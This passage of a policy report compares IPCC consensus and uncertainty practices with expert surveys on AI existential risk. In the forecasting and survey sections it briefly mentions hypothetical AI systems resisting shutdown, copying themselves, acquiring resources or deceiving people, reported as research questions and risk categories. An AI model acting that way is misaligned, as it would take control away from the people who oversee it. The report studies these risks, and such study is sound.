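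Unlike written comments, records of the approval sessions show which governments resist a proposed change. Hai (2025) used these records in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* to work out which governments sided with each other on 574 statements in six summaries. The main division was between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as India, rather than between large polluters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The older and newer powers disagree about who should bear the cost of cutting emissions.

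Hai also found signs that these two groups argued less over findings that were still uncertain, but calls this evidence only suggestive. One explanation is that when findings are uncertain, large emitters can all accept a compromise that plays down the science. If this is right, rival powers might agree more easily on a text about a poorly understood danger, such as loss of control over AI, than on one about a well-established danger, and readers could infer little about the evidence from that agreement.

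### The carbon budget, 2013

Governments can approve an idea with large political consequences. The IPCC's 2007 assessment focused on how to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Scientists estimated how much warming each concentration would cause, and economists looked for the cheapest way to reach it. The fifth assessment gave prominence to the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Once the budget is used up, emissions have to stop.

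Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, points out that the carbon budget does not appear in the 2007 assessment. Lahn traces its rise to ordinary work and negotiation inside scientific and political institutions rather than to pressure from activists. Activists used it afterwards, and it supported calls for net-zero emissions and for leaving fossil fuels in the ground. It also sharpened the dispute over how to share out the remaining budget.

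Large emitters had reasons to want the findings on cumulative emissions cut from the 2013 summary on the physical science, but the passage grew from 145 words in the draft to 275 in the final version, according to Mach and colleagues. Some of the extra words may have been qualifications, so the passage was not necessarily stronger, but the concept survived. One likely reason is that a global emissions budget does not single out any country. Governments could accept a limit for the world and leave the argument about each country's share to the climate negotiations.

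### Country groups, 2014

The 2014 mitigation summary was meant to show which kinds of country were responsible for emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries had taken the lead in making measurable cuts. Emissions in several developing countries had since grown quickly, and governments were negotiating the protocol's successor, the Paris Agreement. Grouping countries by income would have drawn attention to that growth at a bad time for those countries.

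Both sides had facts to cite in their written comments. One comment, which Hughes places on the developed countries' side, objected to a sentence giving those countries much of the responsibility for climate change because of their past emissions. It cited an estimate that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft concentrated on the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. Charts of recent emissions, emissions since 1850 and emissions per person can all be accurate, but each makes different countries look responsible.

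A side meeting tried for three days to solve the problem and failed. Governments then removed the figures and the accompanying paragraphs. Hughes reports that they removed four figures, while Mach and colleagues count three. The section on international cooperation also shrank, from 677 words to 233. The governments that opposed grouping countries by income explained that policymakers would use the summary when negotiating a new agreement.

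The authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and Robert Stavins, who had drafted the text on cooperation, posted the missing section on his blog. The evidence was therefore public, but readers of the summary had little reason to look for it, because governments had also removed the references to the relevant parts of the full report. Readers would have learned more if the summary had included the figures and recorded who objected to them, as the early rule on differing views suggested.

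### Fossil fuels, 2022 and 2023

During the sixth assessment, governments disputed the phrase "the phase-out of fossil fuels". China suggested replacing it with "the phase down of unabated coal power" and an end to inefficient subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India preferred to remove it. Hai reports that fossil-fuel producers succeeded in having references to the need for a phase-out removed. The 2022 mitigation summary uses "phase-out" only once, about "emissions-intensive facilities".

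"Unabated" means without technology to capture the emissions. Hughes counts seven times in the 2022 session when Saudi Arabia tried to add the word to sentences about cutting emissions. Unlike a hedge such as "may", it changes what the sentence is about. A call to reduce unabated fossil fuels leaves room to keep burning coal and gas if the carbon dioxide is captured. Where the underlying studies assume some emissions are captured, adding the word makes a sentence more accurate. But repeating it throughout a summary can make capture seem a larger part of the solution than those studies support.

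The argument mattered for the synthesis report that governments approved in March 2023, because a synthesis largely repeats findings from the earlier reports. That December, the United Arab Emirates presided over COP28, the annual UN climate conference, where many delegations wanted a commitment to phase out fossil fuels. The conference president claimed there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. A spokesperson later defended this as "quoting the science". Hai argues that the IPCC's near-silence on phase-outs helped make the claim possible.

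The original phrase was open to a reasonable objection. The IPCC's task is to inform policy without prescribing it, and whether the world "needs" to phase out fossil fuels depends on how much warming it is willing to accept. But the authors could have met that objection by naming the temperature limit. Removing the phrase let a politician present its absence as a scientific finding, when producing countries had lobbied for the removal. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a misleading omission.

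### What governments gain from approval

The main defence of approval is that governments cannot easily disown findings they have accepted word by word. Mach and colleagues describe the science as jointly owned by governments and researchers after approval. Geden (2025) notes that governments usually do not challenge the agreed official view in the UN climate negotiations. Those negotiations also work by consensus, so a delegation that reopened the science could hold up everyone else.

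Government approval gives a report only limited protection. At the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had already approved its summary. The Emirati conference presidency later used the sixth assessment selectively, despite its approval.

Governments can also act on science without formally approving it, as they did with the ozone treaty. But the comparison with the IPCC is imperfect, because replacing CFCs was a problem for a few industries, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects almost every part of an economy. More governments therefore have a motive to reject climate science, which makes it more valuable that they promise not to by approving the IPCC's reports. They have made no such promise about the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, because they do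 not formally approve its reports.

### The timetable for the seventh assessment

Governments also decide when the IPCC publishes, and in the current cycle they have been unable to agree. The co-chairs proposed releasing the three working group reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end that year. A coalition of developed and developing countries supports the plan. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want a longer timetable, arguing that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports.

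In March 2025, governments had just put off a decision on the timeline for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7) for the third time (Climate Analytics, *Battle lines drawn at IPCC plenary as timeline decision successfully delayed*, 2025). The dispute continued into 2026. By then, negotiations had failed in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima (Carbon Brief, *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*).

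Some evidence supports the argument about capacity. In an IPCC survey published in 2009, 31.6% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not done a government review of any product of the previous two assessments, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Hughes thinks the true figure for developing countries was higher, because so few replied. A government that has not reviewed a draft can do little more than make general remarks at the session. But if the reports come out after 2028, governments will have to judge their progress at the second stocktake without them.

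## How climate scientists write about uncertainty, and how readers understand it

Disagreement among scientists can disappear from a report before any government comments on it. Scientists writing an IPCC chapter first have to agree with one another, then answer critics over three drafts. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* (Amelung, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes this process from the experience of one co-author, who was a lead author of the fifth assessment's chapter on health. It suggests that chapter authors respond to criticism by avoiding clear statements, and settle for vague ones wherever scientists do not fully agree.

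The IPCC's remedy is calibrated language, which uses fixed terms with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current version, which has one scale for confidence and one for likelihood. Authors used it for both the fifth and sixth assessments.

### Confidence and likelihood

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this step, so authors have to explain their reasoning in the chapter. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

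Likelihood is the probability of an event or outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence and likelihood scales measure different things. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore warn against treating confidence as a probability, and against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

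In 2007, the IPCC judged it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. On its likelihood scale, that means a probability of at least 90%. Under the 2010 rules, authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. On the confidence scale, the same finding could therefore read: "Heat waves and heavy rain will continue to become more frequent (high confidence)." Readers could not work out the probability from that sentence, because "high confidence" has no percentage attached.

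The IPCC has moved a finding from its likelihood scale to its confidence scale. In 2007 it said humans had "more likely than not" contributed to an increase in intense hurricanes, meaning a probability above 50%. A later special report gave this finding "low confidence", according to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013). A reader comparing the two reports cannot tell whether scientists had lowered their estimate of the probability.

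Likelihood terms can also hide disagreement within a team of authors. An author who puts the probability of an outcome at 67% and another who puts it at 99% can both accept "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups can also converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. These estimates would still not show whether a different team would have judged the same evidence differently. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, notes that the panel generally does not assess that kind of uncertainty.

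Government delegates also use the scales to argue about wording. At the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" because it said "dominant" was not calibrated language, and it regularly urged authors to delete statements they could not quantify. Germany, however, argued that established facts did not need calibrated language.

### What readers make of the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. The 223 volunteers, aged 18 to 71 and from the University of Illinois community, read 13 sentences from the 2007 assessment, four of them reworded for the study. For each sentence, they guessed what probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

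One group saw only the sentences, and another could also click on the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw percentages beside every term, either the official range or a narrower one inside it. The table below gives the median guesses for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Term | Official range | Median guess, words only | Median guess, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
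| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, people's guesses were too close to 50%, especially for the stronger terms. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, and the median guess for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". The table of definitions helped only a little. Of the people who could consult it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who could not. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better, but the share of guesses outside the official range fell only from 53% to 41%. Some of the reworded sentences contained double negatives, which might have confused people, but guesses did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

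*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Readers' guesses at what the probability terms meant were again too close to 50% in every sample. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Seeing the numbers also made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters for intergovernmental texts because many officials read them in translation or in a second language. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese interpretations were much further from the official definitions than the British ones.

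These studies tested the public, and officials who work with IPCC reports may understand the terms better. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft the 2014 mitigation summary, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. The intelligence officials who approved the phrase "serious possibility" in 1951 had not objected to it either, and they turned out to have meant very different odds by it.

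Budescu recommended printing a numerical range beside every term and moving the boundaries of those ranges closer to how people ordinarily use the terms. Without these changes, readers will tend to underestimate dangers that scientists call "very likely" and overestimate those they call "very unlikely". If an assessment called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, many readers might think the chance was about one in three.

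### The sea-level range of 2007

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. It left any acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica out of that range because its experts could not agree on how fast the ice would flow into the ocean.

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged it stable for the 21st century and gave a highly uncertain figure for how quickly it might disintegrate later. New observations then undermined that judgement. In early 2002 a large part of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce such events. Some experts thought the faster flow was a temporary fluctuation, but many others reconsidered the future of the West Antarctic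 ice sheet.

According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors could have used the models and warned about their limits, published a variety of rough estimates, or presented their figures as a probable lower bound. Instead they added up what they could calculate reasonably well: the expansion of warming water, and melting from mountain glaciers and the surface of the ice sheets. They also included a small amount for ice flow, assuming it would continue at about its recent rate.

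The summary disclosed this choice. Its table of projections described them as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text acknowledged that there was "no consensus" on how large these changes might be. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus focused policymakers on expected outcomes and played down extreme ones. In passages that Grist reprinted, they pointed out that the new range was narrower than the one from 2001 and had a lower upper end. The narrower range made the projections look more certain, although scientists had become less sure about the ice. The physical science summary also dropped the earlier long-term figure for West Antarctica.

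The low end of the range, 18 cm, also looks odd. It averages 1.8 mm a year over a century, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Unless that was a temporary burst, the rise would have had to slow by almost half to match the low end.

Susan Solomon and other scientists who had worked on the assessment disputed this criticism in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers notice numbers and often ignore qualifications. Oppenheimer later told IEEE Spectrum that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, for example, was citing the published range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal. That is one anecdote, but the Illinois experiment supports the general point, because a table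 of definitions one click away made little difference to readers.

Experts soon published much higher figures. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, lists four assessments after 2007 that concluded the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. Some individual estimates reached two metres. Most of this work missed the IPCC's deadline, so it does not prove that the IPCC's writing team already expected such a rise, but the team had seen some of the new methods and results.

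O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out why IPCC authors made no prediction for West Antarctica. New data was the main reason, but the choice of authors and the way they worked together also contributed. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to the study's conclusions, which Curry (2012) quotes at length in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. The conclusions also note that the IPCC's working group on impacts did publish a range for long-term ice loss, with a statement of its confidence. Curry, a climate scientist who has criticised the IPCC's reliance on consensus, found no "shenanigans" in the story. She thought the scientists had been overconfident in 2001 and then failed to explain why they had changed their minds.

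A minister who read only the table's numbers would have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried about sea-level rise. That is distortion by the definition used for government texts, even though the authors disclosed what they had left out and no government seems to have asked for the omission.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level range is part of a wider pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because their profession values restraint. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, had already complained of "scientific reticence" about ice sheets and warned that too much caution is dangerous.

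There is some evidence that IPCC reports have understated climate change. Sea level rose 3.3 mm a year, more than 50% faster than the IPCC had projected in 2001. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the 2007 assessment had simulated. IPCC projections also omitted the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists' best guesses were often more severe than the figures in IPCC reports.

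An episode from ozone research suggests why scientists might hold back. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

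There is evidence against the theory too. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected more warming and a greater rise in sea level than occurred. Its next three temperature projections, taken together, were about right. Its conclusions on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a group of ten experts who later reviewed the subject. The clearest underestimates concern ice and sea level, where models lacked important processes, and an incomplete model can produce a low figure even if the modellers are not afraid of sounding alarmist. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several causes and that they examined few cases. Three of the four also wrote the 2012 study of West Antarctica, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

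Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) instead attribute the IPCC's conservative reporting to its openness about uncertainty. If they are right, IPCC reports could sound cautious even when their authors did not fear criticism.

AI researchers may not face the same pressure to avoid drama, since many leading figures in the field signed a statement about extinction. But Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency to avoid drama is stronger in groups than in individuals. If they are right, a panel of AI experts would write a milder assessment than some of its members would on their own.

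### Which parts would work for AI

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI researchers have no established process for reaching consensus on policy, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, create one modelled on the IPCC. The paper, which predates the UN's own scientific panel on AI, credits the IPCC's calibrated terms with reflecting disagreement honestly. The sea-level range is a counterexample to that claim, although it predates the 2010 guidance, which encourages authors to report extreme outcomes.

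AI experts could use more of that guidance for risks they can measure. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to assign a likelihood when they can estimate a probability or range, and only a level of confidence when they know little more than the direction of a change. When a process is poorly understood or nobody can measure it, authors should rate only the evidence and the agreement. Experts might be able to use the more precise terms for fraud committed with AI, because it leaves victims and records that researchers can count, but they probably could not use them for loss of control.

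Authors can also base a likelihood on a formal survey of experts, but only if they have high confidence in the result. Experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to check their estimates against, and surveying more experts would not provide any.

The ten invented experts introduced earlier gave estimates from 0.1% to 50%. "Very unlikely" covers seven of these estimates and "unlikely" covers nine, but no term on the scale covers all ten. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would describe them more accurately, but a government reading that phrase would not learn that one expert's estimate was 50%. Publishing all ten estimates would show this without implying that any of them was reliable.

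Other parts of the method need no new data. Members of an AI panel could write down their views before discussing them, and explain in the text how they reached each judgement. They could also follow the advice to assess causes and effects separately. For example, they could report how far experts agree that people could lose control of AI systems, and then how far they agree about the harm if that happened.

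Deciding what to put in the summary would be harder. The chapter on uncertainty warns that the IPCC's system pushes knowledge that does not fit the scales out of its "key findings". Mastrandrea and colleagues allow low-confidence findings, but ask authors to reserve them for "areas of major concern" and explain why they are included. An AI panel that followed this rule would have to decide whether loss of control was a major concern before including a low-confidence finding about it, and AI experts disagree on that question.

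## What AI experts disagree about

Two experts can agree about what an AI system does today and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. They may expect different things from future systems, give different weight to a small chance of disaster, or care most about different harms. A government text that reports only that "experts disagree" leaves out why they disagree.

### Four disagreements

Experts disagree partly about what current systems do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes a survey respondent who thought that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Researchers can test related claims about behaviour, such as whether a model will resist being switched off. But the systems change quickly, so an expert's correct claim about one model may not hold for the next.

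Experts can accept the same test results but extrapolate from them differently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of expert debates, cites Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks developers can manage catastrophic risks by improving AI gradually and fixing problems as they appear. His opponents answer that nobody could fix the mistake after an existential catastrophe. The factual question is whether a good record of fixing recoverable mistakes is evidence about irrecoverable ones.

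Even if experts agreed on the probability of an unlikely disaster, they could still disagree about how much it should matter. If an event that would kill all eight billion people had a probability of 0.1%, the expected number of deaths would be eight million. Some people think that number justifies a large effort at prevention, while others distrust any calculation that multiplies an enormous harm by a probability nobody can check.

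Experts also disagree about which harms deserve attention first. In summer 2024, a University College London team surveyed AI researchers for *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for general misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for job losses. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, concludes that the survey "suggests not". But each person could name only one worry, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% might still have named misinformation because it is already happening.

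More evidence could settle some of these disputes. *Why They Disagree* finds that experts arguing about existential risk differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over which outcomes are desirable. Values matter more in debates about AI companions, where people also disagree about what counts as a good human connection.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from a survey held in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly all of them estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and each also received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

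| Outcome | Median estimate | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects (e.g. human extinction), assuming machines can do every task better than people | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes one of these | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes one of these within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

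The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI and 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But both groups were random and had hundreds of members, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

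Wording affected other answers too. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, mentions an even larger effect in another study. Participants gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Only one study seems to have found an effect of that size.

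The means were well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. For the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports as "extinction risk", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. News reports simplified the survey in the same way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, warns in the AI Impacts document that this simplification can mislead, because some respondents had other disasters in mind.

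Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Far more people were worried about familiar harms. False information, such as deepfakes, was a "substantial" or "extreme" concern for 86% of respondents, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

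In 2023, most of these researchers expected advanced AI to do more good than harm, but more than half saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The diplomats at Bletchley could not have used these results, which came out in January 2024, but the 2022 edition of the survey had already found the same 5% median.

### Tools and agents

Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to look for the beliefs behind such estimates. Those who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and are concerned about catastrophe.

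Many experts hold some opinions from each side. According to Field's abstract, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the figure in the results table is 77%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% total 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are real but some people exaggerate them.

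Field also asked how well people knew terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. 21% knew the term well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, although the abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. People less familiar with the term were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

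This is weak evidence that the sceptics are mistaken. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that may be due to the safety researchers, about ten people at most, who use these terms at work and were by far the most worried group. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find runaway AI implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field had participants read a short text about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so treating unfamiliarity as a sign of error would cast doubt on their views too.

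The 2023 survey of AI authors allows a test with many more people. AI Impacts picked out the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Field could still be partly right, because having thought about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms. But a government adviser would have little evidence for dismissing sceptics as uninformed.

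### Eight weeks of argument

One project gave sceptics plenty of time to become familiar with the arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and all the worried participants were experts in the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

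The sceptics and the worried participants hardly changed their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' went from 25% to 20%. Persuasion by the sceptics doesn't explain all of that fall. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

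The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while the other side would be reassured if there was none. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a typical pair would be once they knew the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability. The gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

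Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. Both sides thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

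The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

When asked about the next thousand years, and about harms that included huge falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried participants 40%. Both sides could therefore accept a statement that AI might one day do humanity catastrophic harm. A statement limited to extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 would expose their disagreement, because the worried participants think that outcome is more than a hundred times as likely as the sceptics do.

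The two sides disagreed less about what to do. Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates uncomfortably high. One thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers nearer and smaller disasters. It reports a study that surveyed 272 experts three times between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures against it.

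The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception or the ability to design weapons, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both averages fell to about 12% with what the study called "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

"Catastrophe" here means something much smaller than extinction, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside those of the 2023 survey. A million deaths would count, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

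The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no history to learn from, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. They also had no common priority. Each could choose three top concerns, and only 27% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 project with the sceptics, now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A summary that reported only each expert's best guess would therefore make them sound too sure.

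In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

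Asking people to predict a panel's future opinion can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early result because it had misinterpreted such a question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel.

The update also suggests that people who expect fast progress are not always the most worried. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Yet 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. These answers are weak evidence of what each group thinks about extinction, since someone can expect AI to be good for 20 years and still fear that it will cause extinction later.

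### Company heads and prominent critics

Some of the people who met ministers in 2023 have given higher estimates than the median researcher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk of xAI has described AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation.

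*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists researchers' estimates of AI risk: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun's estimate is close to zero, according to Field. All these statements date from 2025 or earlier, and Bengio's is from 2023. They are hard to compare because many of the speakers gave no time frame, and some meant extinction while others meant a wider range of disasters.

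The treaty proposal cites such quotations and the 2023 survey to support its claim of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) poses a significant threat of catastrophe. This overstates the evidence, because 38% of AI authors in the survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most gave a lower chance.

Company leaders also have unusual timelines. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts predict far less progress than company leaders do when they warn that superintelligence is imminent. But at least one of the panel's forecasts may prove too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the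 year left.

### Who is missing

Most of these experts come from rich Western countries, which matters especially for UN texts because most member states are elsewhere. In the Delphi study, 79% were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than average. Those who responded gave higher estimates of extinction risk and expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample might have shown more concern. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

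The choice of discipline also matters. Grace and colleagues invited people who publish technical AI research, and critics told Scientific American that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, where researchers study harms such as discrimination. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on the harms of AI, some of whom had put themselves forward. These people may be more worried than other AI experts. In the 2023 project with the sceptics, the worried participants came through referrals from staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. The project can show why the two sides disagreed, but not how many experts are on each side.

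Few of the samples provide much information about employers. About 18 of Field's respondents (16%) were industry researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median answers from people in industry and people in universities were both at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that do not build the most capable models.
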